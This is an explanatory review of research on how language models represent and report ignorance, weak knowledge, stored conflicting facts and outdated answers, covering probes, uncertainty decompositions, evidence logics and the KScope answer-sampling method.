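# Whether language models distinguish ignorance, uncertainty and conflicting knowledge

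## What separates not knowing, being unsure and holding two contradictory facts?

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it can predict each next word well from the words before it in a very large body of writing. In the process, the weights also come to store facts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the prompt. It is uneven because the training text may omit a fact, mention it once, or contain two versions that cannot both be true. A model can give much the same hesitant answer in all of these cases, and it can also confidently give an answer that is no longer true. Researchers study whether these conditions differ inside the model, whether the difference affects its behavior, and whether the model can report it.

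Suppose B recently replaced A as a team's coach, and four hypothetical models are asked, "Who coaches this team?" The first model's training data doesn't mention the team. The second's mentions B once, in passing. The third's includes many pages naming A as coach and many naming B. The fourth's includes a great deal about A, all written before B took over.

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, rather than looking up an answer. Software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The following numbers, invented for illustration, show what the four models might compute.

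| What the model read | Probabilities for the coach's name | State |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the team | A 2%, B 2%, other names 96% | Absent knowledge |
| One passing mention of B | A 2%, B 12%, other names 86% | Weak knowledge |
| Many pages naming A, many naming B | A 45%, B 45%, other names 10% | Stored conflict |
| Many pages naming A, none naming B | A 95%, B under 1%, other names the rest | None of the three |

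Absent knowledge, or ignorance, means that nothing in the model's parameters favours the right answer over other candidates. Weak knowledge means that the parameters favour one answer only slightly. A stored conflict means that the parameters contain two or more incompatible answers to the same question, each learned from training text. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, create stored conflicts deliberately by training models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on pairs of invented biographies that differ in only one fact, such as the person's university. In a context conflict, by contrast, the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls stored and context conflicts "intra-memory" and "context-memory" conflict, respectively.

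The model that read only about A has one consistent, well-supported answer that has since become false, so it is in none of these states. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing. A change in the world after that date is called drift. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a difference between the recorded answer at the cutoff and the recorded answer now, whether or not the model ever learned the earlier one. Drift therefore depends on the world and the cutoff date, not on whether the model gives an outdated answer.

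A model's wrong answer may be out of date, or it may match no recorded fact at all. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022, who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, but the correct answer was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left before the cutoff, so the answer was already out of date when the training text ended. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model named Bilić, who is not in the recorded list of coaches. They class this as a confabulation, an invented answer that matches no recorded fact, but note that a gap in the records could produce the same label.

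A model can also give an outdated answer when it has stored both the old answer and the new one. If our last model had also read a few pages about B, it might have stored the newer name but still answered A because A had a stronger influence on its output. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish this case from a missing fact.

### Definitions by content and definitions by behaviour

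The definitions above concern what training left in the parameters. Researchers can't read that directly, so they often define the states by the answers a model gives. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a model's knowledge of a question as a probability distribution over possible answers and look at its modes, the answer or answers with the highest probability. Knowledge is absent if every possible answer is a mode, conflicting if several but not all are, and consistent if only one is. Conflicting and consistent knowledge can each include or miss the right answer, which makes five statuses in total.

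This scheme is useful, but it divides the cases differently. Our outdated model would count as "consistent wrong", along with a model that had learned a plain mistake. The scheme has no separate category for weak knowledge. A slight lead for B counts as absent or conflicting knowledge until there are enough samples to confirm it, and as consistent after that. A model that knows nothing about the team may also give consistent answers if one surname is common among coaches in that country, because it may put most of its probability on that name.

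Equal probabilities can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses predicts heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. An even split between A and B may come from two stray mentions or from hundreds of pages, and formal theories of evidence try to capture this difference. The two stray mentions would be a borderline case, because the evidence is both conflicting and weak.

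A model's failure to give an answer does not show that it lacks the knowledge, either. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) definitions and asked for the word. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word begins with *u*, it gave the right word in 20 of 20 samples, compared with 0 of 20 in a fresh set of attempts without the hint. Across the six models, among English words that a model had failed to produce 21 times, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over a retry without it. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot exclude the possibility that the models searched for any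 word fitting both the letter and the definition, instead of retrieving a stored one, but 21 wrong answers were still weak evidence that a model did not know the word.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for each token (a word or part of a word) from the hidden states of the layer below. A hidden state is a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden states to compute the probabilities of the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token question produces 320 hidden states, any of which may carry information that the final answer does not show. Studying hidden states requires access to the model's weights, so most of the internal evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

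A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. To build one, a researcher might collect the hidden states from a thousand questions about coaches, label each question by whether the model answered correctly, and fit a formula that predicts the label. The formula is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a "yes". The researcher then tests the probe on questions not used in the fitting.

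Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector of wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.8 gives the wrong answer the higher score in four out of five random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, used AUROC to compare hidden states. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it could solve school mathematics problems, and computed the probability of "yes" implied by the hidden state at each layer and word position. The state that best separated solvable from unsolvable problems was at layer 27, before the final layer.

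Probes only read a model's hidden states, while activation patching and steering change the computation so that researchers can observe the effect. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, take a hidden state from a run on a dated question ("As of 2024, who was the head coach of...") and insert it into a run on the undated version. If the answer switches from the old coach to the new one, the copied state contained something that can determine which coach the model names. Steering adds a vector, called a steering direction, to hidden states to push the output one way. Researchers often compute this vector by averaging the hidden states from two sets of examples, such as confident and unconfident answers, and subtracting one average from the other.

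### Differing, using and reporting

Discussions of what a model "knows about its own knowledge" often conflate three questions: whether ignorance, uncertainty and conflicting knowledge are different states inside the model, whether changing that difference would change the output, and whether the model can report the difference in words. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and a "yes" to one does not settle the others.

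A successful probe is evidence only that the states differ. In their survey of methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a hidden state may contain information, perhaps left over from earlier processing, that no later layer uses. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations.

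A probe may also detect a different property from the one its builder intended. People write more about famous teams, so a probe for "the model knows the coach" could turn out to measure fame. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did badly on negated versions of the same statements, which suggests that they had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe's accuracy with that of one trained on random labels. This guards against a probe flexible enough to fit anything, but not against one that measures fame instead of knowledge.

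*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a gap between what a probe can detect in a model's hidden states and what the model answers. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a balanced yes-or-no test of validity, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid cases with an AUROC of 0.964. The probe's success should be discounted somewhat, because much of the signal came from how plausible each candidate sentence was regardless of the premises.

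In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline to answer. They built a steering direction from 25 questions on which the model was highly confident and 25 on which it was not. Pushing hidden states towards high confidence made the model decline less often, and pushing them the other way made it decline more often. This is good evidence that something like confidence affects Gemma's choices. The experiment sorted questions only by confidence, so it doesn't show whether Gemma treats ignorance and conflicting knowledge differently.

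Interventions also have limits. Elbadry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a researcher can change an answer by steering along a direction the model does not normally use. The opposite test, which Barez and colleagues call amnesic probing, erases the direction a probe found and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Even if it doesn't, the model may have been using the information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere.

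Xia and colleagues found that signals computed from their six models separated failed from successful naming, while the models' stated confidence did no better than chance. Neither reliably separated the failed words a model would recognise from those it would not, a distinction that is closer to the one at issue here and evidently harder to draw. Even a correct report may have no bearing on what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model navigating a simulated grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way. The report came from a separate query, which may have drawn out information that played no part in the original decision.

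### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of information, so more information can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts ambiguous phrases and questions with several valid answers as aleatoric. "Who coaches this team?" would qualify if the club had a men's and a women's team and the user had not said which. A model that doesn't know a fact and a model that has seen only one passing mention of it both have epistemic uncertainty.

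The boundary depends on what an observer could find out. A coin toss is the standard example of randomness, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*).

Stored conflict fits neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic category well. It is arguably aleatoric, because the training data disagree and the usual definitions mention noise in the data. It is also reducible, as epistemic uncertainty is, because the question has a single right answer and one dated announcement from the club would settle it. But the model already has the right answer, B's name, and lacks a reason to prefer it to A. More undated pages of the same kind would leave the split between the two unchanged.

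Theory does not resolve how to separate these states. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no problem to two possibilities, either that the outcome is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. This learner has maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but almost none if it means how many hypotheses remain. Another school measures distance from the training data, so its answer depends on how much the learner has seen of similar cases. A model split between A and B is in much the same position as this learner, because it has ruled out nearly everyone else and the two remaining names are incompatible.

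So far, measurements have not reliably separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, including some on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two categories as insufficient on their own for language models.

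The model that read only about A lacks information, as anyone who had read this week's sports pages would say, and lacking information is the definition of epistemic uncertainty. But the model puts 95% of its probability on one name, so a method that measures the spread among its answers will find almost none.

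## Why can one confidence number not tell the three states apart?

Entropy, the usual measure of spread, can also mislead when a model does spread its probability over several answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. Xiao and colleagues compare two distributions over three answers, (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The terms are 0.518, 0.518 and 0.332 for the first and 0.442, 0.464 and 0.464 for the second, so both entropies are about 1.37 bits. Yet the first distribution has two leading answers, as a stored conflict between coaches A and B would, and the second has only one. Their own tests therefore count the leading answers.

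Other single numbers fail to separate other pairs of distributions. The probability of the top answer separates these two, at 0.45 against 0.60. But it is also 0.45 when a model has a clear favourite and no conflict, giving one coach 45% and spreading the rest thinly over dozens of other names.

Methods that produce a single uncertainty score are worse at picking out wrong answers when a question has several acceptable answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 such methods on five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1). Each of its 539 base questions comes in three versions, one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Each method is rated on how well its score picks out the wrong answers, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, semantic entropy (the spread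 of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning) was rated 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several acceptable answers. The models' stated confidence dropped further, from 0.611 to 0.262, and all the other methods did worse too. When asked to name a desert animal, a model that knows twenty spreads its probability over all of them, and the score makes this look like ignorance.

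### Evidence for and evidence against

Logicians studied a version of this problem in computers that receive statements from several sources. In the 1970s Nuel Belnap, building on work by J. Michael Dunn, proposed a logic with four values instead of two. A statement's value records whether the computer has received only the claim that it is true, only the claim that it is false, neither, or both. Classical logic handles the last case badly because any statement follows from a contradiction. A database that contained both "A coaches this team" and its denial would therefore imply any claim about any other team.

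Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, describes the values as pairs, with support for the statement first and support against it second. True is (1, 0), false is (0, 1), neither is (0, 0) and both is (1, 1). There are two ways to rank these pairs:

- **By truth.** A value ranks higher if it has at least as much support for the statement and no more against it. False is at the bottom and true at the top. Neither and both lie in between, and neither of the two outranks the other.
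- **By information.** A value ranks higher if it has at least as much support on each side. The value "neither" is at the bottom and "both" is at the top, with true and false in between.

*Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) describes a graded version in which evidence for a statement and evidence against it each get a number from 0 to 1. For the statement "B coaches this team", pages naming A would count as evidence against. A model with no knowledge of the team would be at (0, 0), one that had read a passing mention of B might be at (0.1, 0), and one with a well-documented conflict might be at (0.9, 0.9). A probability only gives a position between false and true, not how much evidence the model has, so the first and third models would both be in the middle.

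### How ignorance and conflict both become 50:50

Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, keeps a similar record using numbers that can be combined. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of answers as well as single answers. If A and B are the only candidates, mass on {A} is evidence for A, mass on {B} is evidence for B, and mass on {A, B} is evidence that the coach is one of the two, without favouring either. In full ignorance, all the mass is on {A, B}.

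Now suppose that two independent sources disagree. The first puts 0.9 on {A} and leaves 0.1 on {A, B}, while the second puts 0.9 on {B} and leaves 0.1 on {A, B}. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses pair by pair and gives each product to whatever answers the two sets share:

- {A} from the first source and {B} from the second share no answer. Their product, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is the conflict.
- {A} and {A, B} share A, which receives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B receives 0.09 in the same way.
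- {A, B} and {A, B} share both answers, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 stays on the set.

The rule then discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by their total, 0.19, so that they add up to 1 again. This gives 0.47 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.05 for the set.

Placing a bet requires turning these masses into ordinary probabilities. A common method, due to Philippe Smets, splits the mass on a set equally among its members. Ignorance and the conflict then both become 50:50, ignorance because the whole mass of 1 splits in half and the conflict because its two sides were already equal. The table adds three more cases, using 0.1 for a stray mention and 0.9 for strong evidence.

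| What the model read | Mass on A | Mass on B | Mass on {A, B} | Conflict | Betting odds, A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the team | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50:50 |
| One passing mention of B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 45:55 |
| One passing mention of each | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 50:50 |
| Strong evidence for each | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 50:50 |
| Strong evidence for A only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 95:5 |

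Three of the rows have the same odds, and distinguishing them requires both the mass on {A, B} and the conflict. Without the conflict figure, the fourth row would look much like a fair coin toss, which has a mass of 0.5 on each side. The last row is the model with the outdated answer. Nothing in it looks wrong, because these quantities describe how much evidence there is and whether it agrees, not how old it is.

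Applying the theory to a language model would be hard even with full access to the training text. Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, but text is copied from one web page to another, so a thousand pages naming A may come from only a few independent sources. Training also doesn't count sources, so the extra numbers would have to come from something the model computes.

### Getting two numbers out of a language model

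*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, which requires a collection of models that all fit the training data. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. It equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which counts as aleatoric, plus a term for how much the models disagree, which counts as epistemic. If ten retrained copies of a model each give A and B 50%, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If five copies are certain of A and five are certain of B, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

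Training many copies of a model and comparing their answers might separate ignorance from stored conflict. Copies trained without any text about the team could each give a different surname, while copies trained on the same contradictory pages could all show the same split between surnames. But retraining a large model many times is very expensive, and Liang and colleagues note that a language model has too many parameters for the usual approximations. The method also has a theoretical limit. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that estimates based on collections of models, or on the consistency of repeated answers, are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

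Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, propose a method that needs much less computation because it takes both numbers from a single run of one model. Before computing probabilities, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so *p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ / Σ e^*z*ⱼ. Ma and colleagues argue that the division discards the strength of the evidence, which is what distinguishes two coin tosses from forty. They expect a model trained on a question 3,000 times to have higher scores than one trained on it three times, even if the probabilities are the same, because training raises the scores of suitable tokens.

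Their method takes the *K* highest scores, α₁ to α_K, and treats them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The parameters behave roughly like counts of past observations, so larger values mean that the underlying probabilities are known more precisely. With α₀ as the sum of the scores, the two uncertainties are:

- Epistemic: EU = *K* / Σ(αₖ + 1)
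- Aleatoric: AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) × (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The aleatoric value is therefore close to the entropy of the shares αₖ/α₀ when the scores are large.

Softmax gives three candidate answers a probability of one third each, whether their scores are (1, 1, 1) or (10, 10, 10). But the epistemic value falls from 3/6 = 0.5 with the first set of scores to 3/33, or about 0.09, with the second. The aleatoric value also changes, from about 0.83 to 1.07, so the two values are not fully separate.

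Combining high and low values gives four quadrants. The examples come from Llama-2-Chat's answer to a medical question.

| Aleatoric | Epistemic | Label in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "I do not know" | Recommending chromium to diabetes patients |
| Low | High | "Lack knowledge, but I suggest" | Repeating a supplement it had just named |
| Low | Low | "I am sure" | The fixed phrase "has been" |
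| High | Low | "I know more than one answer" | A comma, where other tokens would also fit |

If the method worked as intended, absent knowledge would fall in the first row and stored conflict in the last. Weak knowledge would fall in the first or second row, depending on how far the favoured answer led. The outdated answer would fall in the third row, with everything else the model had learned well.

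Ma and colleagues tested the method on six Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. Answers counted as right if their wording was close enough to a reference answer. When a language model judged correctness instead, the method's advantage was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66 compared with 0.55 to 0.65 for entropy.

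### Does the size of a score measure evidence?

The scores (10, 10, 10) are (1, 1, 1) with 9 added to each. Adding the same constant to every score never changes the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount. A model whose scores were all 9 points higher would write the same text and have the same training loss, yet its epistemic value would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. Unless something in training fixes the overall level of the scores, the epistemic value could be an accident of how the network developed.

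Ma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the scores (20, 18) and (30, 28), which both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. (The example also shows another weakness. The method uses ratios of scores, and 20 to 18 is nearly even, so its aleatoric value is close to the maximum for two answers even though the model gives one answer about seven times the probability of the other.) They reply with two arguments that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, constrains the level of the scores in practice.

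The first rewrites the ordinary training loss as the loss used in evidential deep learning, a method that trains networks to output evidence, plus a remainder that penalizes the size of the scores. But their sum is still the ordinary loss, which doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, so the evidential loss exactly cancels any pull the remainder exerts on the scores' common level.

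The second is a proof that each training step raises the sum of the top *K* scores. A step raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Over the whole vocabulary, these changes sum to zero. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is right. Its score rises by 0.6 units and the other two fall by 0.3 and 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1, which equals the total probability of the tokens outside the top three. The gain shrinks towards zero as the model learns which few answers are plausible, and after that, thousands more examples would add almost nothing. The proof assumes that the right token is already among the top *K* and that each score can be adjusted separately, whereas a real training step changes weights that all the scores share.

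*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, largely accepts the objection. According to the paper, the training loss does not fix the scale of the scores, which carry this kind of information only because of how the network starts out and the regularisation during training (constraints that, among other things, discourage large weights). The first paper also concedes that the method fails on distilled models, which learn to match a larger model's output probabilities, because their scores lose the strength of evidence. This failure is revealing because ordinary training on text also rewards a model only for its probabilities.

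Evidential deep learning addresses this problem by adding a penalty that pushes the total evidence towards zero on examples the network gets wrong, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes. Ordinary language models train without this penalty. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distinguishes a softmax output, which can represent only average probabilities, from a Dirichlet output, which can also represent how uncertain those probabilities are.

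Even with the penalty, the results are disputed. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that the epistemic uncertainty these networks learn does not vanish even with infinite data, although by definition it should. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concluded that such values are relative rather than absolute. They may rank one case above another, but they don't measure how much evidence there is.

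Still, score size might be a useful signal without being a count of evidence. *Semantic Energy*, which averages the scores of the tokens in a model's answers, offers some support for this. One of its tests uses only questions on which all the sampled answers agreed. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, yet Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 44% of them in a set of Chinese factual questions. The score-based measure separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, and two sets of questions, which is a little better than chance. However, the test compared it only with semantic entropy. Ordinary token probabilities also vary among these questions and might have done as well.

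*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports less encouraging results for an "energy" score from the same broad family, though perhaps with a different formula. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the score's AUROC was about 0.76 for both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On SQuAD and CoQA, where the answer is in a supplied passage, it was between 0.23 and 0.40, so wrong answers tended to get better scores than right ones. A measure of training evidence would probably be less useful when the evidence is in the prompt, but that alone would not explain why the ranking reversed.

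*UT-ACA* (2026) trained a detector with a Dirichlet output on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The detector separated certain from uncertain tokens with a mean accuracy of 70.85%, while the gap between the two highest scores performed close to chance. This suggests that hidden states hold information that simple functions of the scores miss, but it doesn't settle the dispute about score size, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gap unchanged.

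A direct test would use a model with public training data, count how often each fact appears in that data, and check whether the scores rise with the count when the probabilities are equal. None of these papers reports such a test.

### Two presidents and two coaches

Even if the method measured evidence correctly, it would separate ignorance from stored conflict but put stored conflict in the same quadrant as questions with several right answers. In the main example in Ma and colleagues, Llama-2 was asked to name one American president. It gave its top choice for the first word of the name, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377 because it had learned the names of many other presidents, all of which are right answers. If a model instead gives coaches A and B 45% each for a team with one coach, at least one of those answers is wrong. The scores could be identical in the two cases, and neither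 formula accounts for whether two answers can both be true.

Their account of training also doesn't distinguish compatible answers from conflicting ones. If one training example answers "Barack" and another answers "George", each example raises the score of its own name and lowers the other's. The calculation would be the same if the two examples named different coaches of one team. Whether the answers are compatible depends on the question, so a detector would need that information from another source.

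The omission matters because Ma and colleagues class "I know more than one answer" as reliable, so a model with a stored conflict would count as reliable even when it picked one of the two coaches at random. Their experiments couldn't have revealed this problem. In one experiment, models labeled the emotions in tweets and gave a second label when the epistemic value was low. Using this value instead of entropy improved the overall score on all six models, but the two labels were often compatible, since a tweet can express both joy and optimism. The TruthfulQA test only measured whether answers were right, and did not single out questions for which the training text contained conflicting answers.

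These uncertainty measures may also fail to flag outdated answers. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to a small model trained to imitate a larger one whose scores are not public. The paper's diagram of the method shows an "incorrect or outdated" answer with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, which would flag it as unreliable. That is plausible for a fact that was rare in the training data. But if scores grow with the number of training examples, an answer that was true for years and appears on thousands of pages should have high scores and low epistemic uncertainty, just like a current one.

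## What can repeated questioning reveal about a model's state?

Asking a model the same question many times gives a distribution of answers without any access to its scores or hidden states. Two models may both answer "A" when asked once, but over 100 attempts one may answer A every time while the other divides its answers between A and B. Researchers usually also reword the question between attempts, since a model's answer can change with phrasing that makes no difference to a person. It is harder to work out what the spread of answers implies about what the model has learned.

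### Four tests on 100 answers

KScope, the method of Xiao and colleagues, assigns each question one of their five knowledge statuses. For a question with three answer options, they generate 20 paraphrases and collect 100 answers, about five per paraphrase. They ask the model to reason briefly before it chooses. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one medical dataset, the statuses had largely stopped changing by 100 answers.

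Suppose the question is who coaches the team, the options are A, B and C, and B is right. A model names A 44 times, B 38 times and C 8 times, and refuses to choose in the other 10 attempts. KScope applies four tests in order:

1. Are most of the answers invalid? Refusals and answers outside the options both count as invalid. It would take at least 59 of them out of 100 to show a significant majority, and the status would then be "absent". Here there are only 10, so the other 90 answers go on to the next test.
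2. Could the model be guessing evenly? Even guessing would give each option about 30 answers. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 44, 38 and 8 far less than once in 10,000 times, so the test rules out even guessing. Otherwise the status would again be "absent".
3. Do two options lead together? The test considers each possible pair of tied leaders. Only a tie between A and B fits, and it explains the answers much better than even guessing does, so C drops out.
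4. Does one of the two remaining options lead? A and B have 82 answers between them. If the model favoured neither, A would still get 44 or more about 29% of the time, so A's lead is not significant. The status is "conflicting correct", because B is one of the two leaders.

If the split had been 52 to 30, the status would have been "consistent wrong", because chance alone would produce a split like that only about 1% of the time.

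With ten times as many answers in the original proportions, A would lead by 440 to 380. Chance would produce a lead that large only about 2% of the time, so the model's status would change from "conflicting correct" to "consistent wrong". The second test can also miss a slight preference. If a model answered A 28 times, B 36 times and C 26 times, the test could not rule out that it was guessing evenly among the options, and its status would be "absent".

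The tests also treat the answers as independent, although answers to the same paraphrase probably resemble each other. A model that always answered A to ten of the paraphrases and always answered B to the other ten would count as conflicted, even though its answer to each paraphrase never changed.

### Consistent answers were commoner than conflicting ones

Xiao and colleagues applied KScope to nine models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion. The roughly 17,000 questions came from four datasets. Hemonc has questions about whether one cancer treatment did better than, worse than or the same as another in a clinical study. PubMedQA has medical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and HotpotQA has general questions that require combining several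 facts.

Without a document to consult, the models had consistent knowledge, right or wrong, more often than conflicting knowledge. "Consistent correct" was the most frequent status for most models, and it was more common in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. Averaged over the nine models, it was less common on the two medical datasets than on the other two. When knowledge was conflicting, the right answer was usually among the model's leading answers.

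However, these results depend partly on the answer options. Natural Questions and HotpotQA do not come with options, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two wrong ones for each question, similar in type to the right answer. Suppose a model has stored both coach A and coach B as the answer, and B is correct. The conflict can appear only if GPT-4o included A as an option. If both wrong options are coaches the model has never connected with the team, it may pick B every time and count as "consistent correct".

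Giving a model a short list of answers to choose from can also make weak knowledge look strong. The model that had read one passing mention of B gave B a probability of 12%, A 2% and dozens of other names the rest. If it had to choose between B, A and one other name with a probability of 2%, and kept the same proportions, it would pick B three times out of four.

Fixed answer options can also make a model's knowledge look conflicted when it isn't. A model with only enough knowledge to rule out one of three options may divide its answers evenly between the other two. The right answer would then usually be one of those two, as Xiao and colleagues found. An ambiguous question could have the same effect, and in PubMedQA a split between "yes" and "maybe" may reflect uncertainty about a single answer. Two rival answers therefore don't prove that the training text contained a contradiction. Proving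 that requires knowing what was in the training text, as Pham and colleagues do when they train models on contradictory biographies. KScope can also handle open-ended questions by grouping sampled answers with the same meaning, but Xiao and colleagues used only three options to limit the computation.

The first test has a related weakness on medical questions, where a model that refuses to answer out of caution will count as lacking the knowledge.

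Still, the statuses help predict how models behave. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o received a document containing evidence for the right answer. Summarising the document under rules that preserved its content and key wording made it more persuasive for every status except "consistent wrong", for which adding details of a credible source worked better. Using both raised the success rate by a modest 4.3% on average, but the different responses suggest that a steady wrong answer differs from a divided one in more than strength.

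### Lacking an answer and failing to use it

Earlier work divided wrong answers by whether the model could answer correctly under other circumstances. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They first asked each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times drawing at random. If none of the six answers was right, they concluded that the model lacked the answer. If all six were right, they concluded that it had the answer and asked again with a different prompt. They counted a wrong answer at this second stage as an error despite knowledge.

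The second-stage prompts ranged from a plain request for accurate answers to a list of wrong answers to other questions. With these prompts, a model gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions it had just answered correctly six times out of six. Even the request for accuracy caused errors. For example, Gemma had correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" after being told to be factual.

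This split helped somewhat with detection. A linear classifier trained on hidden states sorted TriviaQA answers into right answers, errors where the model didn't know the answer, and errors where it did. It was 60–70% accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% accurate with the milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. Detectors were also better at telling right answers from errors made despite knowledge when they were trained on the model's own errors rather than on a generic collection of true and false answers. This is probably because different models make these errors on different questions. On questions that two models both knew, they shared only 10–36% of the errors that either made.

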